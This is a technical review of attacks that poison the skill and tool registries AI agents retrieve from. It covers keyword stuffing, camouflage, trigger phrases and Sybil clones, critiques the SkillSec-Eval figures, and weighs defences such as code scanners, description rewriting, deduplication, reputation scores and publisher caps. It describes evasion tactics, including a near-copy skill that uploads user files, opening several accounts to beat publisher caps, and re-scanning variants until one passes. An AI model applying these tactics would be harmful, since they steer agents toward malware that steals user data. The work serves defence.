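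The accounts can also be linked. According to VPN Central, the ClawHavoc attackers signed up in late January 2026, shortly before Koi's report. Liu and colleagues found a family of malicious skills, spread over three publishers, that relied on the same packages and infrastructure. OpenClaw checks ClawHub publishers daily for signs of abuse, but under its rules these signs do not prove abuse and only help decide what to review.

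### Forks and competing wrappers

Many honest entries look like clones because they do the same job. Several developers may each write a wrapper (a small tool that passes requests on) for the same popular online service. The wrappers' descriptions are similar because they describe the same service, and their parameter schemas match because the service determines them.

One of Jawad and Brunel's examples is a request to check whether an e-mail address belongs to a disposable domain. Before any attack, the list contained five benign tools, three of which had names that began with "disposable_email". These similar tools limited the attack's effect on this request. With the full swarm of clones in the catalogue, only one attacker entry made the list, in third place.

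Forks are harder to judge. A fork is a modified copy of someone else's work, and almost all of its text may match the original. Developers often make one to fix a fault or add a feature that the original author doesn't want. But Liu and colleagues also found a malicious skill that was 98.3% identical to a legitimate one for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines that made the agent run a supposed backup script, which uploaded the user's files. Intent can be judged here from the added lines, but not from the degree of similarity.

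A fork can also take users from the original without any hidden code. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* tested four models on a choice between a skill and a copy that did the same thing but had a reworded description. The models chose the copy in 77.6% of trials on average. A check that compares descriptions with behaviour would pass such a copy if its description were accurate. Twenty such copies would still be a Sybil attack if one person published them under different names, rather than twenty competitors publishing one each.

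ClawHub's rules are meant to separate these cases by their value to users. They allow large catalogues if the entries are meaningfully different, accurately described, maintained and used by real people. But a new fork has no users yet, and a reviewer may not see a small bug fix as a meaningful difference. The rules also prohibit republishing someone else's skill without permission, so a link to the original and its licence would help an honest developer's case. But an attacker can add the same link, so the reviewer would still need to find out who controls the account and what changed in the code.

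## The experiment that compares all four attacks

SkillSec-Eval's retrieval experiment tests all four attacks on the same catalogue and queries. Other hit rates for stuffing, camouflage, triggers and clones mostly come from studies that used different catalogues, queries and embedding models, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which attack works best.

### Catalogue, queries and retriever

Badhe and Tiwari collected public skills from the SkillMCP marketplace and kept 327 after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. These fall into 15 clusters of 20 to 25 skills, such as database optimisation, cloud cost management and issue tracking. Skills in the same cluster have overlapping functions, so a malicious entry has to outrank realistic competitors. The 440 test queries cover all 15 clusters.

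The encoder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model. Its model card, quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, gives a default input limit of 256 word pieces. The model's tokenizer now allows 512, so the limit in the experiment depends on how Badhe and Tiwari loaded the model.

They stored the vectors in a FAISS FlatL2 index, which compares the query with every entry by straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1,

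|q − t|² = 2 − 2 cos(q, t),

so the nearest entries are also the ones with the highest cosine similarity, and the ranking is the same.

A program produced the malicious entries by altering benign skills. Badhe and Tiwari describe a naive and an optimised form of each attack, but their results have only one row per attack class.

### The three filters

Without a defence, the selector receives the five nearest entries. With the defence, the retriever fetches the 50 nearest, three filters remove suspicious ones, and the best five of the remainder go to the selector. The filters work as follows:

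1. The duplicate filter discards an entry if its instructions are more than 85% similar to those of an entry it has already kept.
2. The description-behaviour check rejects an entry whose instructions use the network or start an outside program, unless the description discloses this.
3. The permission check removes an entry that requests sensitive permissions its description does not justify.

Badhe and Tiwari do not name the similarity measure used for the 85% threshold or report results for other thresholds. It is also unclear whether the other two checks use fixed rules or a language model. In their overview of defences, they also suggest reranking by reputation, but they did not test it in this experiment.

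### Results

| Attack | Hit rate, no filters | Hit rate, filters | Reduction | Attacker entries in top five, no filters | Attacker entries in top five, filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 46.59% | 7.83% | 83% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 68% |
| Semantic camouflage | 61.14% | 9.82% | 84% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 67% |
| Trigger poisoning | 31.82% | 17.50% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 66% |
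| Sybil cloning (15 clones) | 93.20% | 26.59% | 71% | 2.84 | 0.27 | 90% |

*Attacker entries are averages per query. The reductions are relative.*

Clones are the most successful attack by either measure, with or without filters. The filters are least effective against triggers when judged by hit rate. When judged by the average number of attacker entries, they are most effective against clones and about equally effective against the other three attacks.

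The average matters more for a selector that picks at random, which would choose a clone for 57% of queries without the filters (2.84 out of 5) and about 5% with them. Real selectors do not pick at random, and Badhe and Tiwari tested selection in a separate experiment with its own attacks, so the share of these retrieved entries that an agent would use is unknown.

The paper also describes attackers as able to "easily dominate" what the selector sees, but it gives no domination rate. The clone figures show only that the rate is between zero and 48%. It would be zero if every list with a clone held about three, and highest if each of those lists held either one clone or five.

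### How many entries each attack had

The clone attack used 15 entries, but Badhe and Tiwari don't say how many the other three attacks used. The number of entries alone can determine an attack's hit rate.

Suppose the top five were a random draw from a domain's 22 honest skills and m attacker entries, none of them specially written to rank well. The chance of a hit would be

1 − C(22, 5) / C(22 + m, 5),

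where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five entries from n.

| Attacker entries in the domain | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 15 | 94% |

The reported hit rates of 32%, 47%, 61% and 93% lie within this range. One to five ordinary entries per domain could produce the first three rates, and 15 could produce the last. The ranking of the four attacks may therefore reflect how many entries each one had rather than how well each technique works.

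Even the figure of 15 clones is ambiguous. Fifteen copies of one skill would be relevant to only one domain, or roughly 29 of the 440 queries. Clones appeared for 410 queries, so Badhe and Tiwari must have placed them in nearly every domain or made a new set for each query. Fifteen per domain would add 225 malicious entries to the 327 benign ones, making 41% of the catalogue malicious, compared with about 1.2% per task for Jawad and Brunel's ToolFlood.

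The calculation also assumes that the attacker's entries rank independently. Exact copies rank together, so 15 copies of average relevance would still have only a 22% chance of a hit. The 93% could therefore come from varied clones of ordinary relevance or from near-identical clones of a skill that ranks very highly. The average of 2.84 clones per list suggests that the clones had some ranking advantage, since a random draw would give 2.03.

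The 440 queries returned an average of 0.50 trigger entries each, or about 220 in total, but only 140 queries had a hit. Some lists must therefore have held two or more trigger entries, so the experiment did not test one entry per query.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the 440 queries were independent, the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about five percentage points, which is less than the gaps between the classes. The true margin is wider because queries in the same domain are matched against the same skills.

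### Figures that cannot all be right

The stuffing row conflicts with itself in the same way as the camouflage row, because the average number of attacker entries per list is below the hit rate. For stuffing, a hit rate of 46.59% means that 205 lists contain at least one attacker entry, but an average of 0.38 allows only about 167 entries in total. Camouflage has 269 hits but only about 185 entries. In each row, at least one of the two unfiltered figures is wrong, or they come from different sets of queries.

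The filtered results in the same two rows have another fault: the average nDCG@5, a ranking score between 0 and 1, is higher than the hit rate, which is impossible. Badhe and Tiwari report a score of 0.091 and a hit rate of 0.078 for stuffing, and a score of 0.117 and a hit rate of 0.098 for camouflage. An attacker entry in first place counts 1.00, one in second place 0.63, and so on down to 0.39 for fifth. A list's score is the sum of these values divided by the best possible sum. A list without attacker entries scores 0 and no list can score more than 1, so the average score can't exceed the hit rate.

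Those two filtered hit rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of queries. Of 440 queries, 7.83% is 34.5 and 9.82% is 43.2. The other six hit rates do correspond to whole numbers, allowing for rounding. Averaging over several runs, or using a different set of queries for some columns, might explain this, but confirming it would require the results for each query.

The trigger and clone rows pass all these tests. The claim that the filters cut stuffing and camouflage by more than 80% is therefore based on the less reliable half of the results.

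### Which filter did the work

Badhe and Tiwari tested the three retrieval filters only as a set, so the effect of each one has to be inferred from what it does. They did compare partial defences for the earlier stage, at which a registry admits skills. Rules alone let in 52.9% of malicious skills, a language model alone let in 42.9%, and the two together let in 7.9%.

The description-behaviour and permission checks look for hidden behaviour and unjustified permissions, but neither measures repetition or counts keywords. An entry with a stuffed description and harmless code would pass both, and the duplicate filter would keep it too unless its instructions matched those of another skill. The drop from 47% to 8% may therefore come more from detecting the harmful instructions in the test entries than from detecting stuffing. A long keyword list might help a harmful entry pass, because a description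 that mentions uploads and web services could count as disclosing network use.

Badhe and Tiwari credit the duplicate filter with keeping clones from overwhelming the list. In the toy catalogue, if the three clones share the same instructions, the filter keeps the one at 15 degrees and discards the other two, so the selector receives one clone and tool A. The attacker no longer dominates the list, but the remaining clone still counts as a hit.

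Removing clones that match one another would have cut their appearances from about 1,250 to 410 at best, one for each list that had a clone, so the hit rate would have stayed at 93%. But only 117 lists still had a clone after filtering, so something else cleared the other 293. Either the description-behaviour and permission checks did this, or the duplicate filter removed clones because they matched an honest skill.

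The latter could easily happen, because the malicious entries are altered copies of benign skills. If the filter works down the list in order of rank, it keeps whichever of the two ranks higher and discards the other, so a copy that outranks the original replaces it. The filter has no information about which came first. The malicious presentation skill that Liu and colleagues found, a 98.3% copy, would be far above the 85% threshold.

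The pool of 50 is also large enough for this test because 15 clones cannot fill it, so honest skills always remain to replace the entries the filters remove. An attacker with several hundred entries in one domain might fill most or all of the pool, leaving the filters few or no honest skills.

### Honest skills removed by mistake

The four hit rates aren't enough to judge a filter, because one that deleted every entry would bring them all to zero. The share of benign skills it removes also matters, but Badhe and Tiwari don't report that for retrieval. When a language model compared descriptions, instructions and permissions at admission, it rejected 20% of benign skills. Their check on updates to existing skills flagged 37% of benign updates.

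At a 20% error rate, the retrieval filters would remove four or five of the 22 honest skills in a typical domain. Other entries from the pool of 50 would move up to keep the list at five, but the skill the user needed might be gone. None of the reported measures would show this, because they all count only attacker entries.

The test also favours the duplicate filter because Badhe and Tiwari removed duplicates from the catalogue before they began. The catalogue therefore probably contained few of the forks and near-identical wrappers that such a filter would wrongly discard in an open registry.

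Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLifeBench*, a benchmark of 388 security scenarios for skills, rate SkillSec-Eval as only partly measuring both usefulness and harm. Their own tests show why it helps to record the two together. Agents under attack completed 77.5% of tasks, but they completed only 65.2% of tasks without also achieving the attacker's goal.

### Why triggers and clones survived

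Badhe and Tiwari say that triggers and clones have higher filtered hit rates because these attacks exploit the "mathematical density of the vector space", not just inconsistencies in the metadata. They conclude that filtering after retrieval cannot be a complete defence.

They do not define density. Jawad and Brunel use the word to mean having several attacker entries close to each query. With that meaning, the explanation is that more entries near a query give more chances for one of them to pass the filters, which can be tested against the results.

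| Attack | Hit rate left after filtering | Attacker entries per hit, no filters | Ranking score per hit, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger poisoning | 55% | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Sybil cloning | 29% | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17% | 0.8 (impossible) | 0.40 |
| Semantic camouflage | 16% | 0.7 (impossible) | 0.34 |

*The first column is the filtered hit rate as a share of the unfiltered one. The others divide the average number of entries and the nDCG@5 score by the hit rate.*

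The explanation is plausible for clones. The stuffing and camouflage rows suggest that any single entry passes the filters about one time in six. At that rate, 17% of hits would remain if all the clones on a list passed or failed together, and 42% would remain if three clones passed or failed independently. The actual figure of 29% lies between the two.

Density does not explain the result for triggers. By the same reasoning, 1.6 entries per hit should leave at most about 25% of hits, but 55% remained. Triggers had about half as many entries per hit as clones but survived almost twice as often, the opposite of what density predicts. Density in the sense of a neighbourhood crowded with legitimate skills doesn't explain the result either, because strong competitors make it harder for an attacker's entry to stay in the top five.

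A more basic difficulty is that an entry's position in the embedding space doesn't affect the description-behaviour and permission checks, which use its text and permissions. Position affects only the duplicate filter, and only if that filter keeps the higher-ranked of two similar entries.

This suggests another explanation. When trigger entries appeared at all, they were nearly always at the top of the list, with a ranking score of 0.94 out of 1. If they still shared most of their instructions with the benign skills they came from, the duplicate filter would often have kept the trigger entry and removed the original. Stuffed and camouflaged entries ranked lower, so the filter would more often have removed the attacker's version. The four attacks come in the same order in the first and last columns, which fits this explanation. But there are only four data points, two of them from the faulty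 rows, and this explanation also depends on the originals having stayed in the catalogue.

The trigger entries may also have contained less undisclosed behaviour. Adding a phrase to a skill's description doesn't require an undisclosed network call, and Badhe and Tiwari do not describe the harmful behaviour in each class. Running each filter alone and recording what it removed would distinguish between these explanations.

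### Later versions, data and replications

The only version of the paper found so far is the first, dated 16 July 2026. A copy of its Hugging Face page stored in August 2026 linked no dataset or model. The security company Promptfoo covers the paper in its catalogue of published attacks, under the title *Lifecycle poisoning of reusable agent skills*. Promptfoo found no code or data from Badhe and Tiwari and lists no independent reproduction. It repeats the retrieval figures without checking whether they are consistent. It does note that the paper names two models as the selector, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the set-up and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the results, but this concerns the selection experiment, not retrieval.

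Later work cites SkillSec-Eval without repeating its retrieval test. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) briefly mentions it as a study of resistance to malicious skills, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tests other things, such as whether an agent runs the version of a skill that it selected.

The ClawHub trigger experiment in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* comes closest to checking a single row. It used short lists and one-word queries, so its results can't be compared directly with the 31.82%, but they suggest that a trigger's hit rate depends heavily on how the attacker finds the phrase.

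*MetaCascade* does not sort its attacks into the four classes, but its design would otherwise answer several of the open questions. It draws on a ClawHub collection of 29,543 skills, reports results for each defence separately, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent both retrieves and selects the malicious skill.

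## Which defences work against which attack

A defence can only stop an attack that changes what the defence examines. For example, a filter that examines wording cannot distinguish between two equally fluent descriptions, even if one belongs to malware. Defences for tool retrieval examine an entry's text, code, similarity to other entries, publisher, score under another ranking method, or frequency in results.

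Jawad and Brunel ran the widest comparison of defences at the retrieval stage. They added 100 ToolFlood entries per task to ToolBench's 11,759 tools and tested six defences one at a time, with GPT-4o choosing from a list of five tools.

| Defence | Selection rate | Domination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Instruction filter (Llama Prompt Guard) | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval (BM25 and embeddings) | 84.2% | 85.6% |
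| Deduplication | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for diversity | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Reputation score | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

In the test of 500 requests, hybrid retrieval saved the user from an attacker's tool in a net three cases and deduplication in six. All the figures concern a covering swarm, a form of Sybil attack, so they provide little evidence about attacks that need only one entry.

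### Filters that examine the wording

Llama Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that flags text resembling commands to a model. It is suited to attacks that hide an instruction in a tool description, but none of the four attack classes requires a hidden instruction. ToolFlood's entries only describe tools, and the filter changed neither rate.

Perplexity filters should catch crude keyword lists and the gibberish that some trigger searches produce. They fail when the attacker also searches for fluent text, as ToolHijacker's tool descriptions showed. *SilentRetrieval* gives figures for document retrieval, where its attack plants one passage per target query and limits the passage's perplexity. A filter with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of the planted passages. It would also flag nearly 5% of ordinary passages, because the threshold is just above their 95th percentile. The same threshold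 caught 94.2% of the passages from Joint-GCG, an attack that does not limit perplexity.

Two more elaborate detectors caught only 31.6% and 34.2% of the planted passages in *SilentRetrieval*. Ten human annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of the planted passages and 7.3% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

Yeon and colleagues tested five mitigations on tool selection, most of which target the wording. The figures are again upper limits on the probability of choosing a suitable tool in all ten rounds, so higher is better. In one test the attacker adds tools that look authoritative but don't do the job, and in the other it adds near-duplicates of a suitable tool. The last two columns show the results when the model that writes the attacker's tools has information about how the mitigation works.

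| Mitigation | Misleading tools | Near-duplicates | Misleading tools, attacker adapts | Near-duplicates, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Deduplicating retriever | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SecAlign | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| StruQ | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Monitor for suspicious phrases | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

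StruQ and SecAlign change the selector instead of filtering entries. StruQ separates trusted instructions from untrusted text in the prompt, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Neither raised the limit above 0.33.

The perplexity filter worked surprisingly well against near-duplicates, which should be as fluent as the originals. This is probably because many of their names contained Cyrillic look-alike letters, which a language model predicts poorly. An attacker can leave those letters out, and most of the filter's benefit disappeared when the attacker adapted.

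The phrase monitor worked better where an attack depended on telltale words. It raised the limit from 0.65 to 0.82 against tools whose descriptions justify administrator rights, and from 0.73 to 0.88 against descriptions that use alarming language to make the selector refuse. The four classes of retrieval attack don't depend on such words.

### Scanners that compare the description with the code

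Semantic camouflage is easiest to detect in a skill's code or instructions, so a defence has to examine them. Najjar and colleagues tested two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, that inspect a whole skill package, without running it, before the retriever can index it. In static mode they look for known patterns and suspicious data flows, and in their other mode a language model also examines the contents. The test used 24 CORSA packages, all with the same harmful script, and 2,000 benign skills.

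| Scanner | Mode | CORSA packages found (of 24) | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | static | 0 | 2.35% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | with Qwen3.8-27B | 18 | 2.40% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | with GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3.15% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | static | 0 | 2.80% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | with Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 4.20% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 8.10% |

The static modes flagged dozens of benign skills and none of the malicious ones. The language model mattered more than the scanner. With both scanners, GPT-5.4 found fewer malicious packages than Qwen3.8-27B and raised more false alarms.

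The best result, 19 finds in 24 packages (79%), is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 93%, and a different harmful script could give a different rate.

A false-alarm rate of 4.2% is tolerable only where malicious skills are common. If SkillSpector with Qwen had performed equally well on ClawHub in February 2026, when Koi had found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, it would have flagged roughly 650 malicious skills and 415 benign ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two other registries, where the scanner would have flagged about 124 malicious skills and more than 4,000 benign ones. Only 3% of those alarms would have been correct. A registry could still use the scanner to choose skills for human review, but not to reject them automatically.

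Najjar and colleagues did not optimise their skills to avoid the scanners, but a real attacker could, because both scanners are public. The simplest method is to scan each version before publishing it and discard any that fail. If five in 24 versions pass, as in this test, the attacker needs about five attempts on average.

### Writing the description from the code

Instead of checking the publisher's description, a registry can replace it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, built a system that writes a new description of each tool from its code:

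1. The system finds the function that starts the tool, collects the code it can reach, and has a language model cut out the parts that this tool never uses.
2. A language model describes what remains. Before this step the system deletes all comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them.
3. An agent runs the tool to test each claim in the description, and the system deletes claims that fail.

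The first step prevents a common kind of overstatement. For example, one spreadsheet tool calls a charting function that can draw grid lines, but the tool never uses that option. Given the full function, even Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that users could customise the style of the chart.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the developers' descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones. In seven publicly known cases of poisoned tools, the new descriptions contained none of the harmful instructions or misleading words. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description took 26 seconds to generate and cost about 1.3 cents, so describing 10,000 tools would cost about $130.

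Another test used an attacker who knows the system and puts flattering words into function and variable names. Over 15 rounds, the selector chose the altered tool over an otherwise equal one in 44.7% to 67.4% of cases, with no upward trend. Each of the 12 tools had four tasks, so chance alone would move the rate by about seven percentage points from round to round. An attacker may still gain something by keeping the best version.

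All of this concerns selection. Ye and colleagues did not embed the new descriptions or rank tools by them, so we can only infer the effect on retrieval. It should be strong against keyword stuffing, because the new descriptions would leave out words with no counterpart in the code. They would also leave out most trigger phrases, although a short function name could still contain a word or two of one.

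The system might also expose a covering swarm. If a hundred differently worded entries share the same code, their new descriptions should be nearly identical, and a duplicate filter could remove most of them. To avoid this, the attacker would have to write a different working tool for each entry. ToolFlood's entries have no code, so they would get no description.

The defences are weakest against semantic camouflage. Ye and colleagues assume that the code is not malicious and leave malware to scanners. Their system uncovered undocumented behaviour, such as a spreadsheet tool's refusal to write certain unsafe formulas, so it might also reveal a hidden upload. But it discards statements that it can't test by running the tool, and the test examines only the sequence of tool calls and the returned results, where a silent upload would not appear.

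The system also needs the source code, but many MCP servers run on the publisher's own computers, where nobody else can inspect it. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from a public list and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. With skills, the problem is that much of their behaviour is in written instructions, which the system cannot tell apart from persuasive prose.

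An agent can also discover a mismatch after running a tool. Yeon and colleagues simulated this by letting the agent retry when a tool returned an error or an irrelevant result. In a single round with misleading tools, two retries raised the upper limit from 0.50 to 0.70. Retrying helps against tools that do nothing useful, but not if the first call has leaked the user's data.

### Removing near-duplicates and reranking for variety

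Defences that compare entries with one another are designed to catch Sybil clones. They cannot detect a keyword-stuffed, camouflaged or trigger-poisoned entry that has no clones.

Jawad and Brunel's duplicate filter removes any retrieved tool whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one exceeds 0.92. A covering swarm easily gets past this filter because its entries are close to the query but not that close to each other. The filter lowered the domination rate by about 15 percentage points but hardly changed which tools GPT-4o selected.

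Such a filter can help the attacker. A similarity of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. In the toy catalogue with three clones, the filter keeps the clone at 15 degrees and removes the other two. It also removes tool A at 20 degrees and tool B at 30, since both are within 23 degrees of the higher-ranked clone. The selector receives that clone and tool C, the least relevant of the three benign tools. The two-dimensional example exaggerates how closely tools crowd together, but any catalogue with several benign tools for the same service faces the same risk.

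The usual method of reranking for variety is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It builds the list one entry at a time, and each time adds the entry t with the highest value of

λ cos(q, t) − (1 − λ) · (highest cosine between t and any entry already on the list).

Jawad and Brunel set λ to 0.5 and applied the formula to the 50 best candidates. Suppose an attacker's entry with a similarity of 0.70 to the query is already on the list. The table compares three candidates for the next place, assuming the second and third share nothing with the listed entry except relevance to the query.

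| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the listed entry | MMR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the listed entry | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Differently worded attacker entry | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Benign tool | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

MMR drops the near-copy, but the differently worded entry still ranks above the benign tool. MMR therefore stops near-copies but only weakens a covering swarm, whose entries are worded differently.

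MMR more than halved the domination rate, but the selection rate fell by only ten points. This can happen because MMR always starts with the most relevant entry, which is usually the attacker's, and the selector tends to choose the tool at the top. In one of Jawad and Brunel's examples, a request about tracking learning progress, the swarm held the first four places before reranking and only the first afterwards, followed by four benign tools. For another request, about a language-learning schedule, four of the five tools still belonged to the attacker after reranking.

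Results from Yeon and colleagues are consistent with those above. Their deduplicating retriever also converts look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before it compares names. It scored 0.45 against near-duplicates, the best result of any mitigation, but only 0.24 once the attacker knew about it.

### Reputation scores

Reputation gives established publishers an advantage over new ones, whatever their entries say. Jawad and Brunel ranked tools by

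score = 0.7 · similarity + 0.3 · reputation,

with a reputation of 1 for every benign tool and 0.3 for every attacker's. They chose these values themselves. In a real registry, honest newcomers would have low scores too, and some attackers would have high ones.

With this formula, an attacker's entry must exceed a benign tool's similarity by 0.30 to outrank it. In the toy catalogue, this defeats the clones, the best of which scores 0.77, behind all three benign tools at 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84. But a trigger-poisoned entry at −70 degrees scores 0.79 for a query in the same direction, while the best benign tool scores 0.30. Reputation therefore protects requests that several trusted tools already serve, but does little for the unusual requests a careful attacker would choose.

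The measured domination rate of 56.2% is higher than expected from the formula. It would mean that for more than half of the requests, five attacker entries each beat the best benign tool by at least 0.30. The average similarity between a request and the nearest benign tool was between 0.46 and 0.64, depending on the task, but the attack aims for only 0.70. The result would make more sense if the similarities were on a different scale, or if reranking applied only to a shortlist that the swarm had already pushed the benign tools out of.

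Download counts are a simple kind of reputation, and in the ClawHub experiment they removed most of a trigger's advantage within an hour. An attacker can respond by faking downloads or by taking over an account with a good reputation.

Jawad and Brunel cite a takeover from May 2026 in which attackers hijacked the release pipeline of TanStack, a software project on npm. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages with valid proof of origin.

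### Why a publisher cap fails against several accounts

The cap of two tools per publisher was the most effective defence in the ToolFlood test, but Jawad and Brunel had published every attacker entry from one account. The cap therefore limited the attacker to two of the five places in the list. GPT-4o still chose one of the attacker's tools for 41.4% of requests, close to the 40% expected from a random pick if the attacker always held two places.

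The cap applies to each account, so one person can get around it by opening several. An attacker needs k/c accounts, rounded up, to fill a list of k places under a cap of c tools per account. With five places and a cap of two, the attacker needs three accounts, and lowering the cap to one raises that only to five.

The attacker also doesn't have to plan which account publishes which entry. Suppose the five nearest entries to a request all belong to the swarm and the attacker assigned them to accounts at random. With three accounts, there is a 37% chance that no account has more than two of the five. With 12 accounts, the number that VPN Central's report linked to ClawHavoc, the chance is 94%. Even when the cap removes an entry, the next one in the swarm may take its place.

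A cap therefore works only as well as the registry's control over identities, as Douceur's argument about peer-to-peer networks would predict. If a registry accepts any GitHub account more than a week or two old, an attacker can easily get three. If each account required a verified company or a deposit, a swarm of them would be expensive. An attacker who hijacked a single publisher could then still get two tools onto a list, but couldn't dominate it.

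The cap also hurts honest publishers. One MCP server often offers several related tools, so a request about spreadsheets may match five tools from the same office suite. A cap of two hides three of them, possibly including the right one.

Caps and reputation scores offer little protection against the other three attacks, which can succeed with a single entry. Reputation scores make such an entry less likely to rank high, but a cap doesn't affect it.

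### Lexical scores and rerankers

Hybrid retrieval, which adds lexical scores to embedding scores, should help when an attacker's text is close to the query in the embedding space but shares few words with it, as with a trigger made of unrelated tokens. It should help less against descriptions that a language model has written from sample requests, because these tend to contain the same words as the requests. As expected, it made almost no difference to ToolFlood.

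In one test, using lexical scores lowered the upper limit on correct behaviour. When Yeon and colleagues added misleading tools, this limit was 0.20 with dense retrieval, 0.17 with hybrid retrieval and 0.10 with BM25 alone.

A reranker should be harder to fool with text whose embedding merely points in the right direction. The best evidence for tools comes from CORSA, whose camouflaged skills ranked first least often on the router with the large Qwen3 reranker. Two of the other four routers also had rerankers, but much smaller ones, so a reranker does not in itself guarantee protection.

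*SilentRetrieval* gives the most detailed figures, but they are for document retrieval. The experiment planted one passage for each of 3,452 questions in a collection of 361,000 and measured how often the planted passage reached the top ten. The adaptive version of the attack included the reranker's scores in its search.

| Document retrieval pipeline | Hit rate | Hit rate, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
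| Dense | 84.6% | – |
| Hybrid | 79.2% | not tested |
| Dense with reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Hybrid with reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% |

The two changes worked better together than separately, and even the adaptive attack recovered only part of the loss. Adapting also raised the attacker's time per passage from 15 minutes to 42, or to 51 for the hybrid pipeline. The attacker had the same reranker as the defender, a small model with 22 million parameters. A reranker ten times that size lowered the non-adaptive hit rate to 68.4% without hybrid retrieval, but it added 340 milliseconds to each search, compared with 120 for the smaller model.

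Each passage in this experiment targets one query, so a trigger-poisoned tool entry is the closest equivalent. The results may apply only partly to tool retrieval, because tool descriptions are short and an agent must choose one tool instead of combining several.

Nobody seems to have tested a reranker of this kind against ToolFlood. The MMR result suggests that it would at least have benign tools to promote. MMR selected from the 50 best candidates and put at least one benign tool on about 60% of the final lists, so the swarm had not filled all 50 places for those requests, though a larger swarm might.

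*SilentRetrieval* also includes a defence applied after document retrieval, in which the language model answers the question from each passage separately and then takes a majority vote. With five passages, this cut the share of questions for which the attacker's answer won from 57.5% to 38.2%, and adding hybrid retrieval and a reranker cut it to 25.6%. The defence has no obvious counterpart for tools, because running five tools to compare their results would also run the malicious one, and an attacker who controls most of the retrieved tools would win the vote.

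Having more competitors offers little protection. Najjar and colleagues added 780 skills that resembled the correct ones but did something else. CORSA's skills ranked first for 33.3% of tasks, up from 32.3%, and the whole attack succeeded for 19.9%, down from 22.0%. In document retrieval, enlarging the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million lowered the hit rate in *SilentRetrieval* from 86.4% to 74.2%.

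### Looking for entries that match too many queries

A hubness detector runs a large sample of queries and counts how many result lists each entry appears in. With Q queries, k results per list and N entries, the average count is Qk/N. The detector flags entries whose counts are far above this average.

Keyword stuffing is the natural target, because a stuffed entry is written to match one or more whole domains. In Badhe and Tiwari's catalogue, the average benign skill appears in about seven of the 440 lists. If a single stuffed entry had caused all 205 hits they report, its count would be about 30 times the average. If 15 entries had shared the hits, one for each domain, each would appear in about 14 lists, which is only twice the average and a count that a popular honest tool could easily reach.

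Sybil clones divide their appearances in the same way. The clones in that experiment took about 1,250 places in total. If there were 15 per domain, or 225 in all 15 domains, each appeared in fewer than six lists on average, compared with four for the enlarged catalogue as a whole. A detector that counts each entry's appearances separately would find nothing odd. It would have to group similar entries and count the appearances of each group.

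A selective trigger is even harder to detect. Suppose it responds to one request in every 10,000. A sample of 440 queries has a 4% chance of including such a request, and a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Even then, the entry appears in one list, far below the average count for an entry. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because every other entry's count grows as well.

Habler and colleagues' detector found planted items aimed at single subjects when it used only queries about those subjects. An operator could similarly run separate scans for the most sensitive kinds of request, such as those involving payments or passwords, but these scans could still miss a trigger for one narrow request.

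Unusual closeness to a query might be a better sign of an attack than unusual frequency. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that an optimised trigger can bring a text closer to its target query than a copy of the query would. Honest descriptions would rarely come that close, but an attacker doesn't need to either, because beating the fifth-best tool is enough. No published test has tried this check on tools.

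### The four classes against the defences

In the table, "inferred" means that the result follows from how the defence works but has not been tested directly. "Untested" means that there is no direct test and the likely effect is unclear. Badhe and Tiwari's three filters reduced all four attacks on tools, but the filters were only tested together, so their figures do not belong in any single cell.

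| Defence | Keyword stuffing | Semantic camouflage | Trigger poisoning | Sybil cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | Measured on documents: catch crude insertions | Measured on tools: miss fluent descriptions | Measured on documents: catch gibberish, miss most fluent text | Measured on tools: an instruction filter has no effect; a perplexity filter helps until the attacker adapts |
| Description-behaviour checks | Inferred: rewriting from code removes unsupported keywords | Measured on tools: the best scanner found 19 of 24 packages | Inferred: rewriting from code removes most trigger phrases | Inferred: expose entries that share code |
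| Deduplication and diversity reranking | Inferred: no effect on a single entry | Untested: may remove the malicious copy or the honest original | Inferred: no effect on a single entry | Measured on tools: stop near-copies, only weaken a varied swarm |
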